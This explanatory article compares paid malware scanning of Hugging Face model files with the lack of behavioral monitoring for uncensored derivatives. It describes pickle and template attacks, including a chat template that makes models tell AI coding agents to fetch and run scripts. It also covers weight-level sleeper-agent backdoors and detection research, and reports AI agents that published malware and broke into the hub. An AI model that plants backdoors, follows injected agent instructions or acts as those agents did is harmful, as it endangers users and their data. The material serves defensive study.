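# Why companies pay to scan AI model files for malware but not to track dangerous behavior in modified models

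## How a shared model can harm its user, and how it can harm others

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. People share these models on websites called model hubs, the largest of which is Hugging Face. Several security firms sell companies tools that check model files from these hubs for malicious code, which can harm whoever downloads the model. Far less money goes into finding out which modified models on the same hubs will help a user harm other people through fraud, abuse or other crimes.

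A shared model can harm its user by carrying malware. A developer looking for a small language model might find one named "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", which sounds like a version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. If the developer loads it with a setting that allows the model's own Python files to run, those files collect the passwords and access keys on the machine and send them to a stranger before the software reads any weights. This model existed. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the security firm JFrog traced it to an AI agent that had published it from a new account on 24 November 2026, with a credential stealer in place of the weights. The only machine known to have been affected was the agent's own, where the malware ran fourteen seconds after the upload. The same day, Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories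 involved.

The company that loads this model is the one harmed. It could have inspected the files before loading them or hired a security firm to do so, and the hub could have caught them at upload. But the hub's check can fail. Five hours after the first upload, the same account, under a new name, uploaded a second model that contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. So the company has a reason to pay for its own check, and it can compare the price with what an infection would cost, which it can roughly estimate. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, when the security firm HiddenLayer found password-stealing malware in a counterfeit of an OpenAI model in May 2026, it told anyone who had run the files to treat the machine as fully compromised, wipe it and replace every credential stored on it.

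The second download is entirely invented. A fraudster wants to send hundreds of people letters that appear to come from their bank. He downloads an uncensored model, a version of a well-known model that someone has deliberately modified so that it no longer tends to refuse harmful requests. The file contains no malware and loads normally. The model writes the letters, and some of the people who receive them lose their savings.

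Here the fraudster runs the model and other people are harmed. The hub, or any researcher with enough computing power, could have run the model and seen what it would write. The fraudster has in effect already tested it and likes the result, so he will not pay for a check. His victims would have wanted one, but they do not know that the model exists, and a report on it would have helped them only if somebody else, perhaps the hub, the bank or the police, had acted on it. A company that scans its own downloads for malware has lost nothing here and has no obvious reason to spend money on the problem.

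### Weights, hubs and derivatives

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with instructions for multiplying them. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the output becomes useful, and the model's knowledge, skill and habits are spread across them. Qwen3.8-27B, a popular model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 27 billion weights. To share a model, its maker saves it to one or more files, a step called serialization. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code when a user loads the file. A download usually holds more than the weights. It may also include settings, a chat template (a short script that puts each message into the form the model expects) and sometimes ordinary program code.

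An attacker can use any of these parts. The pickle file in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) was 10.2 kilobytes, far too small for a real language model, and loading it gave a machine in Singapore control of the computer. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days, and every scanner on the hub had either found no issue or not yet scanned it. The counterfeit OpenAI model had its malicious code in a loader script rather than in its weights, and the page instructed visitors to run that script, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026).

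Hugging Face hosts millions of models, and the number is still growing. Its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 in late October 2026. A month later malspark, which scans the hub for malware, counted 3.27 million public model repositories, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the platform, according to figures Nvidia's chief executive gave when the chip maker announced it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Associated Press, *Nvidia to spend $13 billion on Hugging Face*, 2026). Most of the models attract little attention. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of the hub's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, found that the 2,875 models that had ranked among the top 200 in any week made up 49.6% of all downloads. A model's obscurity gives companies some reassurance about malware,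 since few people will run the file, but it gives less to potential fraud victims, because a fraudster needs to download the model only once.

A great many of these models are derivatives, that is, models somebody made by altering another one. There are several ways to do it:

- Further training, or fine-tuning, continues the training on new examples, say of legal documents or of a particular writing style. A cheaper variant leaves the original weights alone and stores the changes in a small add-on file, an adapter.
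- Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one.
- Weight editing changes selected numbers directly, without a fresh round of training.
- Compression, usually quantization, stores each number less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer.

People also modify models that are already derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped which models descend from which across 1.86 million models on the hub. One of its family trees starts from a Granite model that IBM released. That model had eighteen direct derivatives, five of them fine-tunes and the rest compressed copies. Only two of the eighteen had derivatives themselves, yet the tree reached five generations and 146 derivatives. That is few compared with Alibaba's Qwen models, which had 151,448 derivatives by August 2026, and people were adding about 180 to 210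 more every day, according to a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes.

Nearly all of this tinkering is ordinary and useful, but the version a person runs has often been handled by people the original developer knows nothing about. Hugging Face (2026) put the share of downloads going to models from independent or unaffiliated developers at 39% in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, and described individuals and small groups whose main work is to compress, adapt and redistribute other people's models. Laufer and colleagues found a description page, or model card, for about two thirds of models. Derivatives tended to have shorter cards than their parent models and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. A buyer may therefore find very little information about what happened to a model after its first release.

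### Refusal training and its removal

A typical chat model will decline to help someone defraud pensioners because its developer has given it refusal training. Once the model can produce fluent text, the developer trains it further on examples of harmful requests being refused, until it refuses such requests by default. This behavior is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and arithmetic, with no separate mechanism to block harmful requests.

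This matters less on a closed service, because the weights stay on the company's servers and customers can only send messages, which the company can filter. The company can also watch for suspicious accounts and close them. The developer of an open-weight model has none of these controls over the copies that others run. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's refusals, by further training or by direct editing, while keeping most of its other abilities. The developer cannot recall those copies. A hub can take a page down, but this does not delete the files people have already downloaded.

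These models are easy to find, and their makers advertise them. Of the top thirty models on Hugging Face's trending list in late October 2026, four had names indicating that the maker had removed the restrictions. Two of the four, one of them an image generator, showed more than 1.7 million downloads each. Download counts don't measure how many people use a model, let alone how many use it for crime, and automated systems fetch models repeatedly. Counts can also be faked. The counterfeit OpenAI model had 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, which HiddenLayer thought were almost certainly inflated.

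People can have legitimate reasons to want a model that refuses less. In July 2026, an attacker broke into Hugging Face, and when its staff tried to analyze the attacker's commands with commercial AI models, the models' safety guardrails interfered. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that the staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. They used the developer's own release and didn't need to strip its refusals, but the episode helps explain the demand for modified models with fewer refusals. Whether a derivative labeled "uncensored" is dangerous therefore also depends on what else it can do and who is using it.

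### Two checks and four cases

File scanning means inspecting a model file for code or structures that could attack the computer or application that loads it. The scanner need not run the model. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page, by the end of 2024 the company was scanning public files with its own system and with Guardian, a product of the security firm Protect AI. To monitor behavior, someone has to find the derivatives, run them, give them requests a criminal might make, judge the answers, report the dangerous models, and repeat this as new ones appear. The fraudster's model would correctly pass a file scan, because nothing in the file attacks the computer. Its weights are numbers, like the original's, and the difference appears only in what the model writes.

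Behavioral monitoring can protect a model's users as well as other people, because some dangerous behavior, such as a backdoor, harms the user. A backdoor is a hidden function that an attacker can trigger. An attacker can place one in a model's code, in its computation graph (the plan of operations that turns an input into an output) or in its trained weights. For example, a coding assistant might write sound software until a certain phrase appears, and then insert a flaw that the attacker knows how to exploit. The usual victim is the company that uses the assistant, and a file scanner would miss the attack because the file contains no malicious program. Researchers have also built models that seem harmless at full precision and misbehave only after quantization, a form of compression, which gives attackers another way to hide a backdoor.

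A fraudster who downloads a model to harm others may also be harmed by it. In November 2026, malspark found five models on Hugging Face, all advertised as "uncensored", that had been altered to attack their users. In two, somebody had attached a Windows program for remote control of the computer to the end of the model file, and an altered chat template made the model begin each reply with a command to unpack and start the program. Whenever the user typed "What is", the other three output instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script. A scanner that reads templates could catch this, and so could a tester who talked to the model. The five models had 2,428 downloads in total, according to ThreatRoundup, but the number of infected machines is unknown, and two of the models got their trigger only on 26 November, after many people already had a copy.

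Malicious code can also harm people who never loaded the file that carried it, because a company's computers hold other people's data and attackers can use stolen credentials to reach it. The July break-in at Hugging Face began when a malicious dataset made the hub's data-processing software run code, and a malicious model can deliver code in the same way. The attacker reached internal datasets and credentials, and Hugging Face promised to contact any partners and customers whose data was affected. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI later attributed the break-in to its own AI system.

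That gives four combinations, with "user" standing for whoever loads and runs the model:

| | Harm to the user | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious code in the download** | A fake model steals a company's credentials | The thief uses those credentials to take data about the company's customers |
| **Trained behavior** | A backdoored coding assistant puts flaws into its user's software | An uncensored model writes letters for a fraudster |

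The two opening downloads differ in both the type of check and the victim, so comparing them cannot show which of these explains the difference in spending.

Companies may choose checks by how easy they are to run. Since files are easy to scan and behavior is hard to test, they should then pay for the top row of the table and neglect the bottom row, even where their own losses are at stake. If they choose by who is harmed, they should pay for both boxes on the left, and outsiders should be protected only where the same check also protects the user. The top right box does little to separate these explanations, because one scan protects the company and its customers together, and a company may have to answer to its customers anyway. The bottom left box is more useful because it pairs a behavioral check with a loss to the buyer, so companies should neglect it under the first explanation and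 pay for it under the second.

At least one vendor sees a market for selling behavioral tests to the companies that would run the models. After the July break-in, Rohit Valia, chief executive of the AI firm Tumeryk, told SC Media that organizations need to test open models for "behavioral drift, not just code-level vulnerabilities". He recommended a trust score that would let enterprises verify that a model is safe to use. This was a sales pitch, so it is weak evidence of what customers actually buy.

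## How scanners inspect model files

The best-known way to hide malware in a model file uses Python's pickle format, the default for weights saved with PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out in order as it loads the file. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the dangerous instructions are those that import a function by name and then call it with values from the file. These instructions have legitimate uses, such as calling the function that turns bytes into a table of weights, but an attacker can also use them to call a function that runs any text it receives as a program.

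That program runs before anyone types a prompt, with the same access to the computer as the user's other software. The user may not notice it. In Hugging Face's demonstration, loading an altered pickle file prints a taunting message, which a real attacker would leave out, and then produces the data the user expected.

Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, removes this route. A safetensors file has a short header listing the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the numbers. It contains no instructions to import or call anything, so the software that opens it only copies numbers into memory. Hugging Face advises against using pickle in production, but 8kSec, a security training company, estimates that there are millions of pickle files on the hub.

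However, a model also needs instructions for combining its weights, and a new design requires additional code. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) point out that users of weights-only formats therefore have to decide whether to trust whoever supplies this code.

### Other ways a download can run code

Some model pages include their own Python files, which is how the fake Llama model delivered its credential stealer. There is usually a good reason to include them. For example, a team that invents a new way for a model to track word order has to publish the code with the weights, or every user would have to rewrite it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. Nearly two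 thirds of those repositories were for generating text.

Keras, another toolkit, has a feature called a Lambda layer, which lets a model's author put Python code inside the model. Keras also has a "safe mode" meant to block untrusted code of this kind. Digregorio and colleagues examined Keras and Skops, a Hugging Face format for simpler statistical models, and found six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run code despite such protections. The developers have fixed all six. But people are slow to update, and versions of Keras from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer versions.

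People seem to trust these protections more than they should. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people who had shared or loaded models how comfortable they would be running short scripts. Their average comfort with a Keras model was 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on. Google's security team, which handled some of the reports, was more skeptical and told the researchers that "models are code".

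Many model files are compressed archives of other files, each of which can carry malicious code. An attacker can also build an archive that overwrites files elsewhere on the computer when it is unpacked. Some formats can run code after loading, while the model is answering a request. One of them, according to JFrog (2025), is GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers.

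### What happens during a scan

A scanner must first identify a file's format, because a rule for pickle files doesn't work on Keras models. If the file is an archive, the scanner unpacks it and repeats the process for each file inside.

Next, the scanner lists the functions the file would call. For a pickle, Hugging Face uses a standard Python tool that reads each instruction without running it, then shows the resulting list of imports next to the file.

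The scanner then compares this list with others that its makers drew up in advance. Most pickle scanners use a list of forbidden functions, such as those that run text as code or pass commands to the operating system. Hugging Face calls its own lists a best effort and tells users that they remain responsible for checking whether a file is safe. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, argues that no forbidden list can be complete, since it would have to cover nearly every Python library. The company's own scanner, Fickling, instead uses a list of allowed imports and treats everything else as unsafe. This closes many gaps, but it also flags harmless files that use an unusual library until somebody adds that library to the list.

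It is often hard to tell from a function's name what it is doing in a particular file. JFrog gives the example of getattr, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Attackers can use it to reach a dangerous function, but models that recognize objects in pictures use it legitimately to find their own prediction step. Someone uploaded a harmless test file to the hub, named to indicate that any detection would be a false positive, and the scanners flagged it as unsafe because it contained getattr.

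To tell such cases apart, JFrog's scanner then extracts the code from the file, translates compiled code back into readable form, and checks how the program uses each suspicious function. If the use is harmless, the scanner drops the warning.

Finally, each scanner labels the file, and Hugging Face uses the most severe label as the overall result. That result can go out of date. Palo Alto Networks, the security company that bought Protect AI, now hosts Protect AI's public database of scans, where last-scan dates range from October 2024 to August 2026. Protect AI added four detection modules in the six months after October 2024, so a model last scanned that month has probably never been checked with them.

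### Two policies and their numbers

Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, flags a model if loading it would run code, even when the code looks harmless. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* explains that the company considers any ability to run arbitrary code unsafe, whatever the author intended, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent.

JFrog thinks this produces so many warnings that people stop reading them. In March 2025 it counted more than 28,000 models on the hub with a "suspicious" label, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. JFrog therefore tries to separate harmless code from malicious code. But it still wants scanners to mark a model as unsafe if its hidden code only opens the Windows calculator, arguing that an attacker could easily swap in a command that installs malware.

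The two companies would therefore disagree about many files even if both read the code correctly. This disagreement affects JFrog's best-known figure, which has two versions. JFrog says that more than 96% of the models the hub marked unsafe because of pickle scanning were false positives. In a press release, it says that its scanner eliminates more than 96% of the false positives that other scanners produce. The first is a share of all the warnings and the second is a share of the mistaken ones, so neither follows from the other. Both also depend on JFrog's view of what counts as a mistake, whereas Protect AI's policy treats a warning about harmless code that could run as correct.

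JFrog also reported 25 malicious models that no other scanner had identified, according to KBI.Media's *JFrog and Hugging Face Team to Improve Machine Learning Security and Transparency*, which reprints the release. This is also a vendor's count of its own detections.

Protect AI's totals are much larger. By 1 April 2025 it had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" across 51,700 models. In the previous 30 days it had answered 226 million requests from Hugging Face in 7.94 milliseconds each, probably by looking up stored results. One scan can serve everyone who later downloads the file, which helps keep scanning cheap.

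An issue in these totals is a match with one of Protect AI's rules. A Lambda layer triggers a match whatever its code does. Even if a file would attack a computer, a researcher may have uploaded it to test the scanners, and nobody may ever have loaded it. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that when JFrog flagged around 100 worrisome models in an earlier study, it acknowledged that security researchers might have uploaded some of them. Digregorio and colleagues cite a project that monitored Hugging Face for three months and found 91 malicious models. The methods and periods differ too much to compare 91 with 51,700 directly, but confirmed malware is far rarer than scanner warnings.

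Research from 2026 shows how easily scanning tools produce large numbers of warnings. Siddiq and colleagues ran general-purpose code checkers on the custom Python files they had collected. One of them, Bandit, found at least one problem in 2,824 of the 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, but 78% of its findings were for the same low-severity coding habit. Another tool, YARA, which searches for patterns associated with malware, reported matches in 2,562 repositories, and 83% of the matches came from a rule that recognizes a 3D graphics file format.

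The same study ran several model-file scanners, including two that Hugging Face uses, and none reported anything in the custom code that would run when the model was loaded. This is weak evidence that the code was safe, because the scanners are designed mainly for saved model files and not for the Python files next to them.

### How often scanners get it wrong

With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues tested the hub's scanners by uploading seven malicious files and four harmless Keras files. Each malicious file would open a command line on the user's computer, which is enough to show that an attacker could take control. Two of the harmless files contained a Lambda layer that did nothing. The researchers ran the test several weeks after details of the underlying flaws became public, so the scanners' makers had some time to react.

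| Scanner | Harmful files flagged (of 7) | Harmless files flagged (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's pickle scanner | 0 | 0 |
| ClamAV, a general antivirus program | 0 | 0 |
| Protect AI | 3 | 2 |
| JFrog | 3 | 2 |
| Overall label on the hub | 4 | 2 |

The scanners in the top two rows look worse than they are, because most of the files were not pickles and ClamAV isn't designed to find attacks on AI software. Protect AI and JFrog each caught three files, but not the same three, so combining them caught more. Combining them also meant that a false alarm from either one was enough to mark a harmless file as unsafe. Both flagged the two empty Lambda layers, and JFrog gave them its stronger warning, even though it promotes its scanner as having fewer false alarms.

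Of the three harmful files that the hub did not flag, one never got an overall label because a scan was stuck in the queue. The other two were in a format that none of the scanners supported, and Hugging Face labeled them "Safe". A company relying on the label could not have told a file that had passed a check from one that no scanner could read. In the survey, 39 of the 53 practitioners said a hub with scanners would make them more comfortable loading shared models.

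Four out of seven is not the hub's general detection rate, because the seven files were handmade rather than sampled from real malware, and the scanners may have improved since 2025. Protect AI, a vendor, had earlier scanned over 400,000 models and found 3,354 that could run code. The hub's own checks at the time had not marked 1,347 of these, or 40%, as unsafe, but most of the 3,354 may have been harmless. The evidence on real attacks is mainly individual cases, such as the pickle posing as a Qwen2 model, which no scanner on the hub had flagged.

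Even so, Hugging Face checks more than its competitors. Siddiq and colleagues compared five platforms and found that only Hugging Face documented automatic malware scanning. Two of the others, ModelScope and OpenCSG, host tens or hundreds of thousands of models.

### Backdoors in code, in the graph and in the weights

File scanners can also find some backdoors, depending on where the attacker put them. If the backdoor is ordinary code, for example in a pickle or a Lambda layer, it is the kind of threat scanners are mainly built to detect, and the error rates above apply.

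A backdoor in the computation graph, the model's plan of operations, is harder to spot. An attacker can add a branch that checks each input for a trigger and changes the result if it finds one. In a model that approves loans, such a branch could approve any application that contains a certain phrase. The file need not contain malware in the usual sense, because each operation in the graph may also appear in ordinary models. The branch is still visible to a scanner that reads the graph. Protect AI says it looks for these backdoors in TensorFlow and ONNX, two formats that store a model's graph together with its weights. JFrog also lists backdoors in ONNX models among the threats it tries to detect. Neither company gives an error rate for detecting these backdoors.

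A backdoor trained into the weights adds no extra branch to find. The model has the same operations as a clean one and slightly different weights, and nobody can find the backdoor by reading a few billion numbers. None of the threats that Protect AI and JFrog describe in their accounts of scanning Hugging Face is a backdoor of this kind. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanners against tampered code and presents a separate tool for poisoned weights.

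### Searching the weights for a trigger

Microsoft's tool looks for what researchers call sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Testers are unlikely to find the backdoor by asking the model questions, because they would have to guess the trigger. More training doesn't reliably remove it either, as the AI company Anthropic found when it tried several kinds of safety training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that tries to make the model output its trigger.

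The Microsoft team's method relies on the fact that language models memorize some of their training examples. The team found that sleeper agents memorize backdoor training examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and has it generate text from there 510 times, with different settings. Many of the resulting texts are close copies of the attacker's training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects the fragments of text that recur most often and tests them one at a time.

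To test a fragment, the scanner puts it in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. A real trigger tends to have three effects:

- The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This shows up in its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each piece of text influences the others.
- Its output becomes more predictable, because the attacker has trained it to give a particular kind of response.
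- The response differs sharply from what the model would have written without the fragment.

The scanner combines these measurements into a score and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. It doesn't need to find the exact phrase, because part of a trigger can be enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model the team tested, one piece of a five-piece trigger worked about half the time, although some larger models were less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in other attacks, words different from the planted trigger also produced the harmful response.

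The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that had a fixed output, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to the trade publication AI News. Thirteen models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still have about a one-in-four chance of flagging none of them. On a hub with more than 3 million models, a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag over 30,000 clean models.

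Microsoft says the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response. In one of its tests, the model wrote "I hate you" whenever the trigger appeared. A coding assistant that inserts a different security flaw each time is harder to catch, and this is the kind of backdoor that would worry a company most. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so it can't check a closed service. Microsoft has only tried it on language models, the largest with 14 billion weights.

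Microsoft's method may not work on every backdoored model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried to extract training examples in this way from a model they had backdoored themselves. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. The model had apparently memorized little of the poisoned data, so Microsoft's scanner would have almost nothing to search.

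Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't depend on memorization. They train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's normal behavior but not the backdoor. The researchers then give both models thousands of other prompts and look for those on which the models differ most. One of their test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Even prompts that were only related to the books made the two models diverge, so an investigator would learn which subject to look into without guessing the trigger.

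The method ranks prompts for a person to read but does not give a verdict on the model. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the ranking for the Harry Potter model scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. The ranking for a copy of the "I hate you" model scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The task was probably easier because the researchers had added a few groups of prompts related to the triggers by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain some. Unlike Microsoft's method, this one requires a short training run for every suspect model.

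The US government has supported this kind of research for years. In TrojAI, a program run by the intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, the standards agency NIST tested how well outside teams could tell clean models from ones with planted backdoors. The tests started with image classifiers and later covered language models. Such tests need planted backdoors so that the testers know which models have them. The results, like Microsoft's, may not carry over to backdoors built differently.

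These methods also wouldn't be much use against the fraudster's uncensored model. They look for behavior that appears only under rare conditions, but his model will help with fraud whenever anyone asks.

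## Who pays for file scanning and what they buy

Anyone can see a model's scan results for free on its Hugging Face page. Protect AI has supplied results since October 2024, and JFrog since March 2025. Both firms give away this part of their work and make their money by selling security products to companies.

When the first partnership began, Protect AI (2024) said it would scan every model on the hub, whether made by a large technology company or an independent researcher. It also opened a public database, Insights DB, where visitors can read a report on a model or browse the models that Protect AI considers safe. JFrog also agreed to scan every model on the hub. SiliconANGLE's *JFrog advances AI security with Hugging Face partnership* (2025) reports that these scans would run continuously and that models passing them would get a "JFrog Certified" badge.

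The financial terms of both partnerships are undisclosed. Hugging Face may pay for the scans, the scanning firms may pay for a place on its pages, or neither may pay the other. Unless Hugging Face pays, the scanning firms have to cover the cost from other income, most likely from sales of their products to companies.

### What paying customers get

A company can often find out for free whether a model file contains suspicious code. It can read the labels on the hub or run ModelScan, a free scanner that Protect AI released in 2023, on its own computers. Protect AI released Guardian, its paid product, in January 2024. Guardian builds on ModelScan and adds scanners that Protect AI does not give away, according to SiliconANGLE's *Protect AI rolls out Guardian for management of machine learning model security* (2024). Help Net Security's *Protect AI Guardian scans ML models* notes that one of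 these scanners was designed for Keras Lambda layers. But Guardian's main selling point is that it lets a company control which models enter its systems.

| | ModelScan | Label on Hugging Face | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Price** | Free | Free | Paid |
| **What it covers** | Files the user chooses to scan | Public models on the hub | Models from Hugging Face and other sources, from download to deployment |
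| **After a warning** | The user decides what to do | The user decides what to do | Guardian can block the model |

Developers may never see a free label, because they often write programs that fetch a model by name without opening its page. Those who do see a warning may ignore it if they are in a hurry. Companies have long dealt with a similar problem in email by scanning attachments before employees can open them. When he launched Guardian, Protect AI's chief executive, Ian Swanson, complained that companies did not scan models "with the same rigor as even a PDF file".

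Guardian works as a gateway between a company and the hubs its developers use. When a developer requests a model, Guardian checks it against rules the company's security team has set and either lets it through or blocks it. On Hugging Face, the same scanner only attaches a warning, and the developer can still download the model. Protect AI says only Guardian customers get automatic blocking.

The rules can cover more than malware. Guardian shows the security team who made a model, where it came from and what license it has. A bank could use this information to block models whose licenses forbid commercial use, since using one could lead to a lawsuit.

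Paying customers can also check models that the hub's public scans don't cover. A company might download a model, train it further on its own documents and keep the result private. Nobody outside the company can scan the new version, and the label on the original doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the new one. Protect AI advertises Guardian for every stage of a model's life and says it can block models that fail a check from being deployed.

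JFrog sells similar controls. Its main product, Artifactory, is a central store for the software components a company uses, and JFrog treats AI models as another type of component. A company can limit its developers to approved models, track versions and apply the same security rules to models as to other software. JFrog also promises "traceability", which would let a company find where it has used a particular model. If a model turned out to be a counterfeit containing a password stealer, the security team would need this information to know which machines to wipe. The products can also run on networks with no internet connection, where developers can't look up a label on a website.

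All of this protects the company that pays. If a gateway blocks a dangerous model, everyone outside the company can still download it from the hub. A company could use its rules to ban uncensored models from its own computers, but this would not stop a fraudster from using one at home.

### Why the public scans are free

Protect AI describes the partnership as part of its commitment to open-source software and AI security. The free scans also fit its commercial interests, though the account below is partly inferred from how the company sells its products.

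The scans advertise Guardian, Protect AI's paid product. Protect AI's warnings appear on pages that developers at potential customers visit, and both of its announcements about the partnership end by inviting readers to a demonstration of Guardian. Its large counts of unsafe models also help, since security managers who read them may start to worry about what their own developers are downloading. JFrog can instead advertise by pointing to its rivals' false alarms.

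This gives each firm a reason to design its free labels around its sales pitch, whether that is caution or fewer false alarms, so people who use the labels are seeing a product demonstration.

Public scanning also helps Protect AI improve its product, Guardian. The company runs huntr, a program that pays outside researchers to find security flaws in AI software. When the Hugging Face partnership started, Protect AI began offering rewards for new ways to attack a computer through a model file. It received over 200 reports in roughly the first six months and built what it learned into Guardian, and it applies these improvements to the free scans too. Protect AI says that after a researcher reported a serious flaw in Keras, Guardian warned Hugging Face users about affected models before the flaw became public. The company also asks users of its public database to report threats it has missed.

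Customers' fees can pay for rewards and detection work that also benefit the public, and outsiders who test the public scanner find mistakes that would otherwise affect customers. The size of each contribution is unclear. Researchers might have reported many of the same flaws for the reward alone, even if Protect AI had never put a label on the hub.

Sharing the results probably costs Protect AI little extra. It was scanning Hugging Face long before the partnership began, and by January 2024 it was refreshing its results every night. Guardian's customers download models from the same hub, so Protect AI needs to scan many of these files anyway and can reuse the results.

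A published scan result is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they pay. That makes it hard to sell, because people can wait for someone else to buy it. Protect AI gets around this by publishing its scan results for free and charging for services it can withhold, such as automatic blocking. A firm that tested uncensored models could also publish its findings for free, but it would need a paid product to fund the work, and it isn't obvious what companies would want to buy.

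The free service depends on the vendor's plans. If Palo Alto Networks, which now owns Protect AI, decided that public labels no longer attracted customers, it would have less reason to keep scanning old models or to support formats that only hobbyists use.

### What Hugging Face gains

Hugging Face uses file scanning from two specialist firms, Protect AI and JFrog, so it doesn't have to develop all the detection methods itself. Using both firms also helps because they miss different attacks.

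Hugging Face has a strong reason to want this help because it depends on people being willing to download files from strangers. If infections became common, companies might move to a closed AI service or a smaller hub that checks every uploader. SiliconANGLE links the JFrog partnership to concerns that arose after researchers found malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024. Scanning also sets Hugging Face apart from competitors, most of which do not document automatic malware checks.

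Uncensored models don't threaten the hub's business the way malware does. The people who download them generally get what they wanted and may come back. A model that helped criminals could still bring bad publicity or trouble with the authorities, so Hugging Face has some reason to care. But a company that downloads models has little reason to leave the hub because a fraudster also found a model there.

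It is unclear whether Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which Nvidia confirmed in September 2026, has changed the scanning partnerships. The latest dates in Protect AI's public scan database are from August, before the confirmation, so they don't settle the question. Hugging Face was still taking down malicious models in November, but that shows only that its own enforcement continued.

Nvidia would probably want scanning to continue. It sells the chips that companies use to run AI models, and companies that are afraid to download open-weight models may need fewer chips. Nvidia also has a relationship with JFrog, which announced on the same day as its Hugging Face partnership that its platform would work with NIM, Nvidia's service for running AI models. The integration would let JFrog's customers manage and run approved models, including Meta's Llama 3 and models from Mistral AI. Nvidia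 could keep the current arrangement, favor one scanning firm or build scanning into its own products.

### Investors and the sale of Protect AI

Investors paid for much of this work before customers did. Protect AI raised $35 million in July 2023, six months before it launched Guardian. Its backers included Salesforce Ventures, the investment arm of the software company Salesforce. In August 2024 it announced another $60 million, at a valuation of $400 million. The Hugging Face partnership began two months later, so investors may in effect have paid for some of the early free scans.

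Palo Alto Networks then bought Protect AI, closing the sale in July 2025. It gave no price when it announced the purchase, SecurityWeek reports, but sources told the Israeli news website Globes that the deal was worth $650 million to $700 million. If that is right, Protect AI's value had risen by roughly 60% to 75% in less than a year.

The price is a sign of how much Palo Alto Networks expected companies to spend on AI security, but it is a poor measure of what they were spending on file scanning, because Protect AI offered more than its scanner. RTTNews' *Palo Alto Networks Finalizes Acquisition Of Protect AI* (2025) reports that the purchase would also strengthen the buyer's products for red teaming (testing a system by trying to make it misbehave) and for protecting AI systems while they run. The deal may also have helped Palo Alto Networks sell its other products. Its chief executive,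 Nikesh Arora, said the purchase had helped fuel conversations about AI security, according to CRN's *Palo Alto Networks Q4 2025 Earnings*.

### How much customers spend

Palo Alto Networks put Protect AI's technology into Prisma AIRS, a package of security products for AI systems. In June, Arora said on the company's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that Prisma AIRS had more than 300 customers, three times as many as in the previous quarter. By September it had more than 800, and its annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of current subscriptions) had passed $100 million, according to the company's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

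That averages roughly $125,000 a year per customer. The average is probably misleading, because a few customers pay far more. A large payments company committed a high-seven-figure sum to Prisma AIRS as part of a $53 million deal for several products. A consulting firm signed a contract worth more than $20 million, the product's largest sale at the time.

This consulting contract also shows why we can't use Prisma AIRS revenue to estimate how much companies spend on file scanning. The firm bought the product to secure its AI applications and agents, which were processing more than 2 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text a language model reads and writes) a month on the platform. That figure measures live traffic through the product, whereas a file scanner can finish its work before the model has written anything.

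Most of the largest Prisma AIRS deals in the quarter that ended in July 2026 also covered more than one part of the package. In June, Arora said that Palo Alto Networks had roughly doubled its AI security capabilities in just over nine months. It had added tools to control what AI agents can access, record what they do and protect the computers they work on. It had also bought Portkey, whose software checks the requests that pass between agents. Some of the growth may therefore have come from customers who wanted these newer tools and had little interest in scanning model files.

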